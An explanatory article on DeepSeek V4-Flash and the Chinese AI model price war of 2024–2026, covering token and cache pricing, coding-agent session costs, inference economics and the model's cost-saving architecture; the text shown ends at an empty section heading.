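# DeepSeek V4-Flash and China's AI model price war of August 2026

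## How AI models are priced and what they cost to run

DeepSeek V4-Flash is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and computer code. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the official version on 31 July 2026. Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco firm that tests AI models, found it by far the cheapest well-known model to run, according to the Reuters report in Gulf Times' *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026). Sources disagree about how the release affected prices. Semafor's *DeepSeek releases cheaper new AI model as China’s price war intensifies* (2026) reported a 50% cut in token costs and interpreted it as an attempt to gain market share, but DeepSeek's public price list, *Models & Pricing*, had shown the same rates in early July. In mid-August, DeepSeek raised those rates to several times their earlier level.

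Eight Chinese companies matter to the story:

- DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou under its founder Liang Wenfeng. It has begun preparing to sell shares to the public, as Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models and is moving heavily into AI.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, of which the largest, K3, came out in July 2026.
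- Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, as a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026) notes.
- MiniMax, whose shares also trade in Hong Kong, makes the model M3.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao assistant and has merged its office software into it, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek V4 Flash最低价发布 AI应用成本拐点已至* (2026).
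- Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, makes the model Hy3.
- Xiaomi makes smartphones and electric vehicles, and also the MiMo models. It answered DeepSeek's V4 prices with cuts of its own, as Chang, in *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China’s cloud providers*, reported.

### Tokens and the three prices

AI companies charge for the use of their models by the token. DeepSeek defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognizes, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A token is often only part of a word. V4-Flash can take in a million tokens at once, roughly the length of a large software codebase or hundreds of pages of documents.

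People can chat with DeepSeek's model for free on its website or in its app. Developers pay to send requests to the model from their own programs through an API (application programming interface). DeepSeek charges them by the number of input and output tokens and deducts the charge from a prepaid balance.

The bill has three prices because the three kinds of token require different amounts of work. Output is the text the model writes, one token at a time. Input is everything the developer's program sends, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The model must process new input before it can write, which produces intermediate results, called the KV cache, that let it continue the text without rereading it. If the provider stores those results and the same text comes in again, the model can skip the processing, and the provider bills the repeated text as a cache hit,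 at a much lower price. Input that the model must process from scratch is a cache miss.

DeepSeek's discount for repeated input dates from August 2024. DeepSeek (2024) counts text as repeated only if it matches an earlier request from the first token, so a passage that recurs in the middle of a request gets no discount. The company's developer guide, *Context Caching*, gives the example of a program that sends a long financial report followed by a question, then the same report followed by a different question. The second request gets no discount because DeepSeek stored the report and the first question together. The system then automatically detects the shared opening and stores the report separately, so a third question about it gets the discount. DeepSeek doesn't guarantee how often requests will match stored text, and it usually clears that text within a few hours to a few days after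 its last use.

In July 2026, V4-Flash cost $0.0028 per million input tokens for a cache hit, $0.14 for a cache miss, and $0.28 per million output tokens. Cached input therefore cost one-fiftieth of the normal input price, an unusually deep discount. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot charged one-tenth of the normal input price for cached input on their leading models, according to prices Franzen (2026) collected for VentureBeat.

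### The bill for one agent session

For each kind of token the charge is the number of tokens times the price, and the bill is the sum of the three:

bill = (millions of cache-hit tokens × hit price) + (millions of cache-miss tokens × miss price) + (millions of output tokens × output price)

The cache discount saves more when more of the input repeats. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, nearly all of the input repeats. A coding agent reads a file, runs a test, looks at the result and edits the file, and each step is a new request to the model. Cloudflare, which also sells access to models, says in its documentation that the agent typically resends all its earlier prompts, its tool definitions and the conversation history with each request, and that often only a few lines are new.

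Several groups measured how much of coding agents' input came from the cache in 2026, and their figures agree fairly well. vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for running models, summarised AgentX, a collection of real coding sessions from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The median session had 43 turns, the median input was 142,000 tokens against an output of only 444, and more than 96% of the input tokens came from the cache. The share was 95.7% in *TraceLab* (2026), which covered two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and 99.3% in the logs of one company analysed in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026). *CacheWise* (2026) reports that the ratio of input to output is about 21 times higher for coding agents than for chat, counting cached input as well as new input.

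A reasonable standard case, then, is a session with 10 million input tokens, 95% of them cache hits, and 100,000 output tokens. That is a long session, though not a freakish one: 43 requests of the median size in AgentX would come to about 6 million input tokens. The output is on the generous side. At V4-Flash's price of July 2026 the bill looks like this:

| Kind of token | Millions | Price per million | Cost | Cost without the cache discount |
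|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, cache hit | 9.5 | $0.0028 | $0.0266 | $1.330 |
| Input, cache miss | 0.5 | $0.14 | $0.0700 | $0.070 |
| Output | 0.1 | $0.28 | $0.0280 | $0.028 |
| Total | 10.1 | | $0.1246 | $1.428 |

The session costs about 12.5 cents. If DeepSeek charged the full input price for all input, it would cost about $1.43, more than eleven times as much. The cache-hit price affects an agent's cost more than any other price on the list. If DeepSeek had set it at one-tenth of the miss price, as its rivals did, the session would have cost 23 cents, and cached tokens would have made up more than half of that. DeepSeek (2026) told customers in September that cache-hit charges are often a large part of an agent's cost.

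At a cache hit rate of 85%, the same session would cost 26 cents, about double. The rate can fall this far because a person stops to think. *TraceLab* found a hit rate of 97.5% when an agent continued straight after using a tool, but only 84.4% when it resumed after a message from its user. In one session, ten minutes of human inactivity were enough to lose the stored text. Short, one-off jobs may get no discount. In *DeepSeek V4-Flash正式版来了* (叶, 2026), a developer testing V4-Flash had it read local files, search the web and write a summary. The job took about 510,000 tokens and cost 0.53 yuan, which is about the expected price with hardly any cache hits, given Chinese list prices of 1 yuan per million tokens for fresh input and 2 yuan for output.

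The formula does not specify how many tokens a model needs for a given piece of work. In the company logs just mentioned, Anthropic's Claude Opus generated four times as many output tokens as Zhipu's GLM while delivering a comparable volume of code. A low price per token saves less money if the model uses more tokens. For this reason, Artificial Analysis also publishes a cost per task, the average cost of the tokens a model uses to complete one benchmark task. It estimated this cost at $0.03 for V4-Flash and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

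### What a provider pays for

The largest costs of running a model are the specialised chips (GPUs) and their memory. A provider either buys this hardware or rents it by the hour. Its cost per token is the hourly cost of the machines divided by the number of tokens they process in that hour, so providers reduce it mainly by processing more tokens per hour.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works this out for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip, uses all its parameters for every token and handles only short texts. (Parameters are the numerical settings that a model learns in training.) To produce a token, the chip must read all the parameters out of its memory and then do arithmetic with them. It can do the two at the same time, so the slower one sets the pace:

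chip time per token = the larger of *pN / (bB)* and *2N / C*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes each one occupies, *B* the bytes the memory can deliver per second, *C* the arithmetic operations the chip can do per second, and *b* the batch size, or the number of requests the chip serves together. The chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch, so the reading time per token falls as the batch grows, while the arithmetic per token stays the same.

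For example, a chip whose memory delivers 2 trillion bytes per second takes 5 milliseconds to read a model of 10 billion parameters at one byte each. A request processed alone uses all 5 milliseconds for each token, but in a batch of 100 requests, each token uses only 0.05 milliseconds of chip time. If the chip can do a quadrillion operations per second, batching more than 250 requests doesn't reduce the time per token below 0.02 milliseconds, because arithmetic becomes the limit.

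Output costs more than input for the same reason. The chip can process a prompt's tokens together, like a large batch, but it has to generate the answer one token at a time. According to figures DeepSeek published for its own service in 2025, a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips processed about 73,700 input tokens per second or produced 14,800 output tokens per second, The Decoder reported.

Long texts also take up memory, because the KV cache of every request in progress has to stay in the chip's fast memory beside the parameters. The longer the texts, the fewer requests fit. The provider uses disks or the server's ordinary memory to store KV caches for text that may be sent again, and has to move them to the chip when they are needed, so a cache hit is cheap for the provider but not free. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the combined work of computing fresh input and storing and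 moving KV caches as the main obstacle to lower costs, now that agents send so much input. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to reduce that burden. For a text of the same length, its KV cache takes up about a quarter as much of the chip's fast memory as V4-Flash's.

Electricity costs work much like chip-time costs. A chip draws power for as long as it is working on a batch, however many requests the batch contains. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) concludes that larger batches can lower the energy per token by spreading the fixed part over more tokens. The effect on the energy used by a whole request varies with the request's length and the hardware. A provider that rents its chips normally pays for power as part of the rent.

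Everything above assumes that enough requests arrive to keep the machines busy. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured how the cost per token changes with the request rate. He ran Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, on two Nvidia H100 chips that together rented for $13.96 an hour, and each request asked for about 256 tokens of output. At one request per second, the machine produced about 920,000 tokens an hour at a measured cost of $15.25 per million. At 25 requests per second, the cost fell to $0.87 per million. These were synthetic requests on a small installation at the cloud company's full list price, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to DeepSeek's costs, but any provider that pays for machines by the hour will also have a higher cost per token when fewer requests arrive.

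Demand falls at night, and in 2025 DeepSeek switched machines to research and training during those hours. Since August 2026 it has charged half its peak rate outside weekday peak hours, which gives customers a reason to move work to less busy times.

### Open weights and resale

V4-Flash is an open-weights model, which means DeepSeek publishes its parameters and anyone may download them and run the model on their own machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameters of their leading models. TensorFeed's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a listing of AI models, gives the licence as MIT, which permits commercial use, including selling access to the model, without paying DeepSeek, provided the copyright notice stays attached.

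Other companies also sell access to V4-Flash. A reseller pays for chips and power but not for developing the model, so it can charge little more than the running cost. This limits what the developer of an open model can charge, at least if resellers can run the model about as efficiently, which they may not. Doubleword lists the July version of V4-Flash at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 for output, about a third less than DeepSeek charged in July. But it charges $0.02 for cached input, seven times DeepSeek's price, and the standard agent session would cost about 25 cents there, twice as much as from DeepSeek. Doubleword specialises in jobs that can wait and charges less for them.

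### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service:

gross margin = (revenue − direct cost) / revenue

An AI company's direct costs are mainly the chips and electricity used to answer customers' requests. Research and training are excluded because their costs do not depend on sales. Investors can therefore use gross margin to judge whether each additional sale brings in money, but a company with a high gross margin can still lose a great deal overall. When the same machines serve customers by day and do research at night, the company also has to decide how to divide their cost between the two.

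Over 24 hours in 2025, for example, DeepSeek's service used an average of 226.75 servers, which would cost $87,072 at a rent of $2 per chip per hour. DeepSeek put its theoretical revenue for the same day at $562,027 and reported a profit of 545%, according to Capital Brief. That percentage is profit divided by cost. Divided by revenue, the usual way to calculate gross margin, the profit is about 85%. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower because it charged for only some of its services and charged developers less at off-peak hours. The cost figure also excludes research and training.

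## Earlier price cuts, from 2024 to July 2026

At its launch in April 2026, V4-Flash cost 1 yuan per million tokens of fresh input and 2 yuan per million tokens of output. Digital Today noted that DeepSeek had charged the same for its V2 model in 2024. V2's price had started the first price war among Chinese AI companies.

### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024, when few people outside the field had heard of the company. Zhipu responded on 11 May by cutting the price of its entry-level model, GLM-3-Turbo, from 5 yuan to 1 yuan per million tokens. On 15 May ByteDance began selling its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and advertised it as 99.3% cheaper than the industry norm. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long, a model for long documents, from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens. Within hours the search company Baidu stopped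 charging for two of its lighter models, ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite. Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek made light models free the next day.

The free offers covered only light models. Baidu went on charging for ERNIE 4.0, its best model at the time.

Alibaba announced further cuts of up to 85% on the last day of 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that reasons step by step before it answers. According to AlgeriaTech, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba kept cutting prices for most of 2025 to protect their market share, and the price war ended only when companies began to raise prices in 2026.

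### Night discounts and a price rise in 2025

In late February 2025, DeepSeek introduced night discounts. Between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, developers paid half the normal price for V3, its general model, and a quarter for R1.

The discounts ended on 5 September 2025, when DeepSeek introduced new prices along with its V3.1 model (DeepSeek, 2025). DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025), a notice to customers, listed fresh input at $0.56 per million tokens, about twice V3's daytime price of $0.27. A developer who had run V3 at night therefore paid about four times as much for fresh input. These prices lasted less than four weeks. At the end of September, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model that handled long texts more cheaply, and cut its prices by more than half.

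### Rising prices in early 2026

Most prices rose in the first months of 2026. On 12 February Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscriptions by at least 30%, for new subscribers only, because, it said, it had to accommodate a rapid increase in users, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026). In April it priced its new model, GLM-5.1, 8% to 17% above GLM-5 Turbo. The investment platform Longport reported that this brought Zhipu's price for coding close to that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that Zhipu's shares rose by nearly 19% at one point after the news. Moonshot also charged more for its new flagship, Kimi K2.6, than for its predecessor.

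Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud providers also raised API prices, by as much as 463%, according to Zhang in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. Zhang gives two causes. The price of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, had risen more than sixfold in six months. Agents were also using so many tokens that cloud providers could no longer cover the cost with subsidies.

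AlgeriaTech took Zhipu's April increase as a sign that the price war was over. DeepSeek released V4 about two weeks later.

### DeepSeek's cuts of April and May

DeepSeek (2026) published a preview of V4 on 24 April in two versions, the large V4-Pro and the much smaller V4-Flash. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, compared their prices with those of the leading American models. V4-Flash, at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, was cheaper than every other small model on his list. The closest was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, at $0.20 and $1.25. V4-Pro was the cheapest of the large models, at $1.74 and $3.48, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. According to Longport's *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave*, DeepSeek called these preview prices and expected to lower V4-Pro's considerably in the second half of the year, once it had more computing capacity.

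The next day, Saturday 25 April, DeepSeek offered a 75% discount on V4-Pro until 5 May, and on Sunday it permanently cut the cache-hit price of all its models to one-tenth of its previous level, as The Star's *China’s DeepSeek prices new V4 AI model at 97% below OpenAI’s GPT-5.5* reported. DeepSeek later extended the V4-Pro discount to the end of May. With both cuts, developers paid a quarter of one-tenth, or 2.5%, of the launch price for V4-Pro's cached input.

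The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens and the cost of the standard agent session. The peak rates are the ones DeepSeek announced in late June.

| Model and date | Cache hit | Cache miss | Output | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, 24 April | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.36 |
| V4-Flash, from 26 April | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| V4-Flash, planned peak rate | $0.0056 | $0.28 | $0.56 | $0.25 |
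| V4-Pro, 24 April | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $2.60 |
| V4-Pro, 25 April | $0.03625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.65 |
| V4-Pro, from 26 April | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.34 |
| V4-Pro, planned peak rate | $0.00725 | $0.87 | $1.74 | $0.68 |

V4-Flash's prices for uncached input and output never changed. The cut in the cache-hit price alone made the agent session about two-thirds cheaper, but a developer who sent short, unrelated requests saved almost nothing. On V4-Pro, the session became 87% cheaper. The same session would have cost $10.25 on GPT-5.5, which charged $0.50 per million cached input tokens. That is about thirty times the session's cost at V4-Pro's new price.

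Developers responded quickly. OpenRouter, an American platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, processed 13.6 billion V4-Pro tokens on 25 April, nearly four times as many as the day before. By late May V4-Flash was the most used model on the platform, with 3.43 trillion tokens in a week, and DeepSeek's share of the platform's traffic had risen to 23.1%, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026). These figures cover only OpenRouter's customers, who can switch models easily and so are probably more sensitive to price than most.

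On 22 May DeepSeek announced that V4-Pro's discounted price, which had been due to end after 31 May, would be permanent. News outlets reported this as another price cut, but developers had been paying that price since April. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) found that in early August some price-tracking websites still listed V4-Pro at $1.74 and $3.48, four times the real price.

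### Xiaomi and Alibaba follow

Four days after DeepSeek's announcement, Alibaba offered its Qwen3.7-Max model at half price, with some free use every day. On 27 May, Xiaomi permanently cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99% and matched DeepSeek's rates, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026).

The 99% figure applies to only one item on the price list. Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), updated five days earlier, shows that MiMo-V2.5-Pro used to cost twice as much for requests of more than 256,000 tokens, for which cached input was 2.80 yuan per million tokens. DeepSeek charged 99% less for V4-Pro's cached input, at 0.025 yuan. If Xiaomi adopted V4-Pro's other rates too, fresh input for shorter requests fell from 7 yuan to 3 (57%), and output from 21 yuan to 6 (71%). The cost of the agent session would have fallen from $2.70 to $0.34.

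Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) attributes the lower prices to engineering. MiMo uses sliding window attention, in which parts of the model draw only on a limited stretch of recent text, so there is less to store. After Xiaomi adapted its software to take advantage of this, the KV cache data it had to move between the chips, the servers' ordinary memory and their disks fell to nearly a seventh, and it could store nearly five times as many tokens. A provider that can store more text gets more cache hits, and each hit costs it less.

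The cut was still a change of course for Xiaomi. Luo Fuli, who leads its work on large models, had warned in April that companies should not enter price wars blindly before finding sustainable business models. Xiaomi's net profit had also fallen by 43.1% in the first quarter.

Use of the models rose sharply, though perhaps not by enough to make up for the lower prices. Daily use of MiMo-V2.5-Pro on OpenRouter rose by 111% after the announcement. If the agent session is typical, a little over twice the volume at an eighth of the price would bring in about a quarter of the earlier revenue. Use of the smaller MiMo-V2.5 rose more, to 1.7 trillion tokens in a week, at least ten times as many as the week before, according to Jungco (2026) in *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices*. If Xiaomi matched V4-Flash's rates for this model, the model's OpenRouter revenue would have stayed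 about the same despite the higher volume.

Alibaba's next offer, on 23 June, was narrower. It cut the price of Qwen3.7-Max by 80% and that of the smaller Qwen3.7-Plus by 60% for international users, every day from 10pm to 8am Beijing time. *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours* (Shen, 2026) reported that the offer applied only on Qoder, Alibaba's platform for coding agents. The API list price therefore stayed the same. Alibaba called it an off-peak discount, but those hours are 10am to 8pm on the US East Coast, and the company told customers in the Americas that they covered most of the working day. If Alibaba serves Chinese and foreign customers from the same machines, the discount costs it little, because many of those machines would otherwise be idle at night in China.

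### Why some companies raised prices while others cut them

A shortage of computing capacity explains most of the increases. A company whose chips are all in use gains nothing from attracting more customers, and can charge more without leaving chips idle. Zhipu was in roughly that position in February, when it had more users than it could easily serve. It also sold coding subscriptions to people who might otherwise have paid for Claude, so it could raise its price and still compete. Hu Yanping of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics similarly said that DeepSeek's cuts might have only a limited effect on top models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

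DeepSeek and Xiaomi had found ways to process long texts more cheaply, and both made their deepest cuts in the price of cached input, where those savings were largest. For a million-token text, V4-Pro's KV cache takes up a tenth of the memory that V3.2's did. Analysts quoted by the Chinese newspaper Securities Daily concluded that DeepSeek's lower prices came from the model's design rather than subsidies.

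Design alone does not explain V4-Pro's price cut. The price fell from $1.74 on 24 April to $0.435 on 25 April with no change in the model's design, and DeepSeek's costs cannot have fallen by three-quarters overnight. Either the first price included a very large margin or DeepSeek accepted a much smaller one to win customers. DeepSeek also had reason to want rapid growth, since by late May it was looking for its first outside investors, at a valuation of $44 billion, according to Caixin.

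Companies also differed in how long they could sustain low prices. Xiaomi and Alibaba have large businesses outside AI, so both can treat cheap AI as a way to bring in customers. Zhipu has no comparable business, and its investors welcomed the increase. It did not join the cuts that followed V4. By August, Zhipu had raised its API prices three times in 2026 and Tencent's cloud division twice, according to Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out in July at $3 for input and $15 for output.

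### The plan to charge double at peak hours

DeepSeek was running short of capacity as well. On the evening of Monday 29 June, it told its API customers by email that prices would double at peak times once the official version of V4 came out, which it expected in mid-July. 蓝鲸财经's *多位DeepSeek API用户确认已收到调价邮件* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, covered the plan that evening, and many other outlets reported it on 30 June. Prices for cached input, fresh input and output would all double from 9am to noon and from 2pm to 6pm Beijing time every day, and would stay the same at other times.

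A company that used V4-Flash only during peak hours would pay double. A service that ran evenly around the clock would pay about 29% more, because the peak lasted seven hours a day.

第一财经's *DeepSeek即将实行峰谷定价* (2026) reported that some developers complained DeepSeek was favouring foreigners over its Chinese customers. This was largely true for Americans, because the peak hours in New York were 9pm to midnight and 2am to 6am. Europeans benefited less, because Beijing's afternoon peak ran from 8am to noon in Copenhagen. Other developers told 第一财经 that even the doubled price was competitive and that they cared more about how much better the official V4 would be.

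DeepSeek said that it wanted to allocate its resources more sensibly and make the service more stable. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) interpreted this to mean that the company had too few GPUs to meet peak demand. This is the most likely explanation, because a company that mainly wanted more revenue could have raised its prices at all hours. The article was wrong to call this the first time DeepSeek had varied its prices by time of day. DeepSeek had offered night discounts in 2025, although the new plan raised prices at busy times instead.

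The official version of V4-Flash arrived two weeks late, on 31 July, and the doubled rates were still not in force in early August.

### OpenAI's cut on 30 July

OpenAI lowered its prices on 30 July 2026, one calendar day before V4-Flash came out. Its announcement, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), is dated 30 July and lists the new prices as starting that day. Park (2026), in *DeepSeek Disrupts AI Pricing with $0.28 Agentic Output Floor*, put the gap at two days. Because Beijing is 15 hours ahead of San Francisco, the gap may have been only hours long.

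The largest cut was to GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Its price fell by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. The price of the mid-range Terra fell by 20%, to $2 and $12, and the price of Sol, the most powerful, stayed at $5 and $30.

OpenAI made this cut three weeks after the model's launch, whereas companies usually wait months, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI attributed the lower prices to efficiency gains. Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs on its chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%, and Sol's experiments had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Those two gains could not pay for an 80% price cut on their own. OpenAI also mentioned years of earlier improvements, without giving figures, and it may have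 accepted a lower margin. Axios saw another motive in the cheap Chinese open-weights models, which were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices.

Luna still cost about 40% more than V4-Flash for input and more than four times as much for output. If OpenAI discounts Luna's cached input by 90%, as it does for its leading models, the agent session would cost $0.41 on Luna and $0.12 on V4-Flash. The difference was smaller in Artificial Analysis's tests, where Luna cost $0.05 per task at the new price and V4-Flash cost $0.03, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Luna scored 51 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, one more than V4-Flash.

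## How V4-Flash works and why it is cheap to run

V4-Flash is cheap to run mainly because it uses only about a twentieth of its parameters for each token and keeps a very small KV cache. DeepSeek also stores the parameters in a compact format and attaches a small module that drafts several tokens ahead.

### Mixture of experts: less computing

A language model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them. In an ordinary model, each token uses all the parameters in each layer. DeepSeek split most of the parameters in each of V4-Flash's 43 layers into 257 small networks called experts, a design known as a mixture of experts. One expert in each layer processes every token. The layer also picks six of the other 256 for each token, and most layers do this by scoring how well each expert suits the token. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V4, V4-Flash has 284 billion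 parameters in total and uses 13 billion for each token.

V4-Flash performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so each token takes about 26 billion operations. It would take about 568 billion if all its parameters were active. DeepSeek's previous general model, V3.2, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, nearly three times as many as V4-Flash.

This reduces computation but not memory use. The next token may need any of the experts, so the provider has to keep all 284 billion parameters in the chips' fast memory. With a large batch, the chips also have to read most of those parameters at every step. If tokens were spread evenly over the experts, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 91% of the experts in a layer.

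A mixture of experts therefore needs very large batches to make full use of the chips. At one byte per parameter, the chip in the earlier example reaches its arithmetic limit at 250 requests with an ordinary model, but would need about 5,500 with V4-Flash. Companies with heavy traffic, such as DeepSeek, can get closer to that number than small resellers can.

Providers usually spread the experts over several chips, so the chips have to send tokens to one another. DeepSeek wrote software that transfers the data for one group of experts while the chips run another group. On general workloads, it ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as well-optimised software without this overlap.

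### Low-precision numbers: less memory

A model's parameters commonly take 16 bits each, but DeepSeek stores the experts' parameters, which make up most of the model, in four bits each. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, gives the size of the official version as 167 gigabytes for 304 billion parameters, including those in the drafting module. That averages about 4.4 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, the model would take up 608 gigabytes.

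Such coarse rounding can make a model worse. DeepSeek therefore also rounded the experts' parameters during post-training, so that the model learned to work with the rounded values.

A provider needs fewer chips to hold the model in this compact format. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) ran V4-Flash on two Nvidia B200 chips. Rounding the parameters further, to three bits, lets the model run on a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

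Low precision also saves time, because the chips have fewer bytes to read at each step. In the batch example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 3,000 requests instead of 5,500. Low precision does not yet speed up the arithmetic itself, because current chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers no faster than two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

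### Compressed attention: less computing and a smaller cache

Attention is the part of a model that uses the earlier text to process each new token. In the ordinary design, each layer stores an entry for every earlier token in the KV cache and compares the new token with all of them, so the cache and the work per token grow with the length of the text.

V4-Flash shortens this history in two ways, which alternate from layer to layer:

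- In 21 layers, it condenses every four tokens into one entry, so a text of a million tokens leaves 250,000 entries. A quick search scores them all and picks the 512 most relevant. The full attention calculation uses only those.
- In 20 layers, it condenses every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens leave about 7,800 entries, few enough for the layer to use them all.

These 41 layers also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most. The other two layers, the first in the model, use only those 128 tokens.

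For a million-token text, V4-Flash stores about 5.4 million entries, compared with 43 million for an ordinary model with 43 layers. DeepSeek also stores most of each entry at 8-bit precision, with 4-bit precision for the part that the quick search uses.

Raschka points out that the compression loses some fine detail of the earlier text. On MRCR, a test of finding details in long texts, the V4-Flash preview scored 78.7 at a million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3, so V4-Flash's result was not unusually poor for a text of this length. V4's scores held steady up to 128,000 tokens and fell beyond that.

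DeepSeek's technical report estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10% as much computing per token as V3.2 and a KV cache 7% of the size. A separate calculation supports the cache figure. vLLM calculates that V3.2's cache for a million-token text would take up 83.9 GiB (about 90 gigabytes) if it used 16-bit numbers. The same method gives 6.7 GiB for V4-Flash's layers, or 8% as much. DeepSeek's figure is probably slightly lower because V4 stores part of the cache as 4-bit numbers.

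The 10% figure applies only to very long texts. Attention takes little computation on short texts, so the ratio should be close to that of the active parameters, 13 billion to 37 billion, or about 35%. The median coding-agent request in AgentX is 142,000 tokens long, so its ratio would fall between the two.

### How a smaller cache lets one machine serve more users

A server with eight chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, has 640 gigabytes in all. V4-Flash's parameters take up 167 gigabytes. If the software needs another 73 for its working data, 400 gigabytes remain for KV caches. Suppose every user is running a coding agent on a text of 142,000 tokens.

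V4-Flash's cache takes up about 3,600 bytes per token. This follows from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which gives 890 bytes for the newer model, about a quarter as much. A cache as large as V3.2's would take up about 51,000 bytes per token. The table compares the two cache sizes, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, as DeepSeek did in 2025.

| | With V3.2's cache | With V4-Flash's cache |
|---|---|---|
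| Cache per token | 51,000 bytes | 3,600 bytes |
| Cache per user | 7.3 GB | 0.51 GB |
| Users who fit at once | 55 | 780 |
| Server rent per user per hour | $0.29 | $0.02 |

The server holds about fourteen times as many users for the same rent. The saving would be less than fourteenfold, because each step takes longer with more users and the chips also have to read parts of the caches. But 780 requests is still well below the roughly 3,000 at which arithmetic would become the limit.

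The small cache also helps explain why DeepSeek can charge so little for cache hits, since it has less to store and load. The uncompressed entries would take up about eight times as much disk space as the compressed ones, so one option is not to store them. In that case, DeepSeek has to recompute only the last 5,504 tokens (128 for each of the 43 layers), which is about 4% of a 142,000-token input.

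### Drafting ahead: less time per token

A language model normally runs all its layers for each token it generates. V4-Flash has a small extra module, DSpark, that guesses up to five tokens ahead. The main model then checks the guesses together in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one token when the chips have spare computing capacity. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own.

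Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, give the time per token as:

time per token = (drafting time + checking time) / tokens gained per round

If drafting takes 2 milliseconds, checking takes 20, and each round yields an average of four tokens, then each token takes an average of 5.5 milliseconds instead of about 20.

The module does not lower the quality of the text. If it gave a word a probability of 50% and the main model gives it 40%, the main model accepts the word four times out of five. After a rejection, the main model picks a replacement so that every possible text is exactly as likely as if it had generated the text alone.

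Guessing all five tokens independently would be fast but could produce nonsense. For example, where either "of course" or "no problem" would fit, the module might write "of problem". DSpark does most of the computation for the five tokens at once, then uses a small extra step to adjust each guess to the one before it.

Checking wrong guesses uses computing capacity that could serve other users, so DSpark estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted and checks fewer when the machines are busy. At DeepSeek's usual load, the chips have capacity to spare. Cheng and colleagues report that limited memory for KV caches and the number of available requests keep batches well below the size that would use the chips fully.

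DeepSeek compared DSpark on real traffic with its earlier module, which drafted only one token ahead. At the same total output, each V4-Flash user received text 60% to 85% faster. When DeepSeek guaranteed each user 80 tokens per second, the machines produced 51% more tokens in total. If the rent for the machines is fixed, that lowers the cost of an output token by about a third.

Coding probably benefits more than conversation, because code is easier to predict. In tests with Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, DSpark gained about 5.1 tokens per round on code and 3.5 on chat. DeepSeek began using DSpark about two weeks after the April preview, so these savings predate the official version.

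### What changed on 31 July

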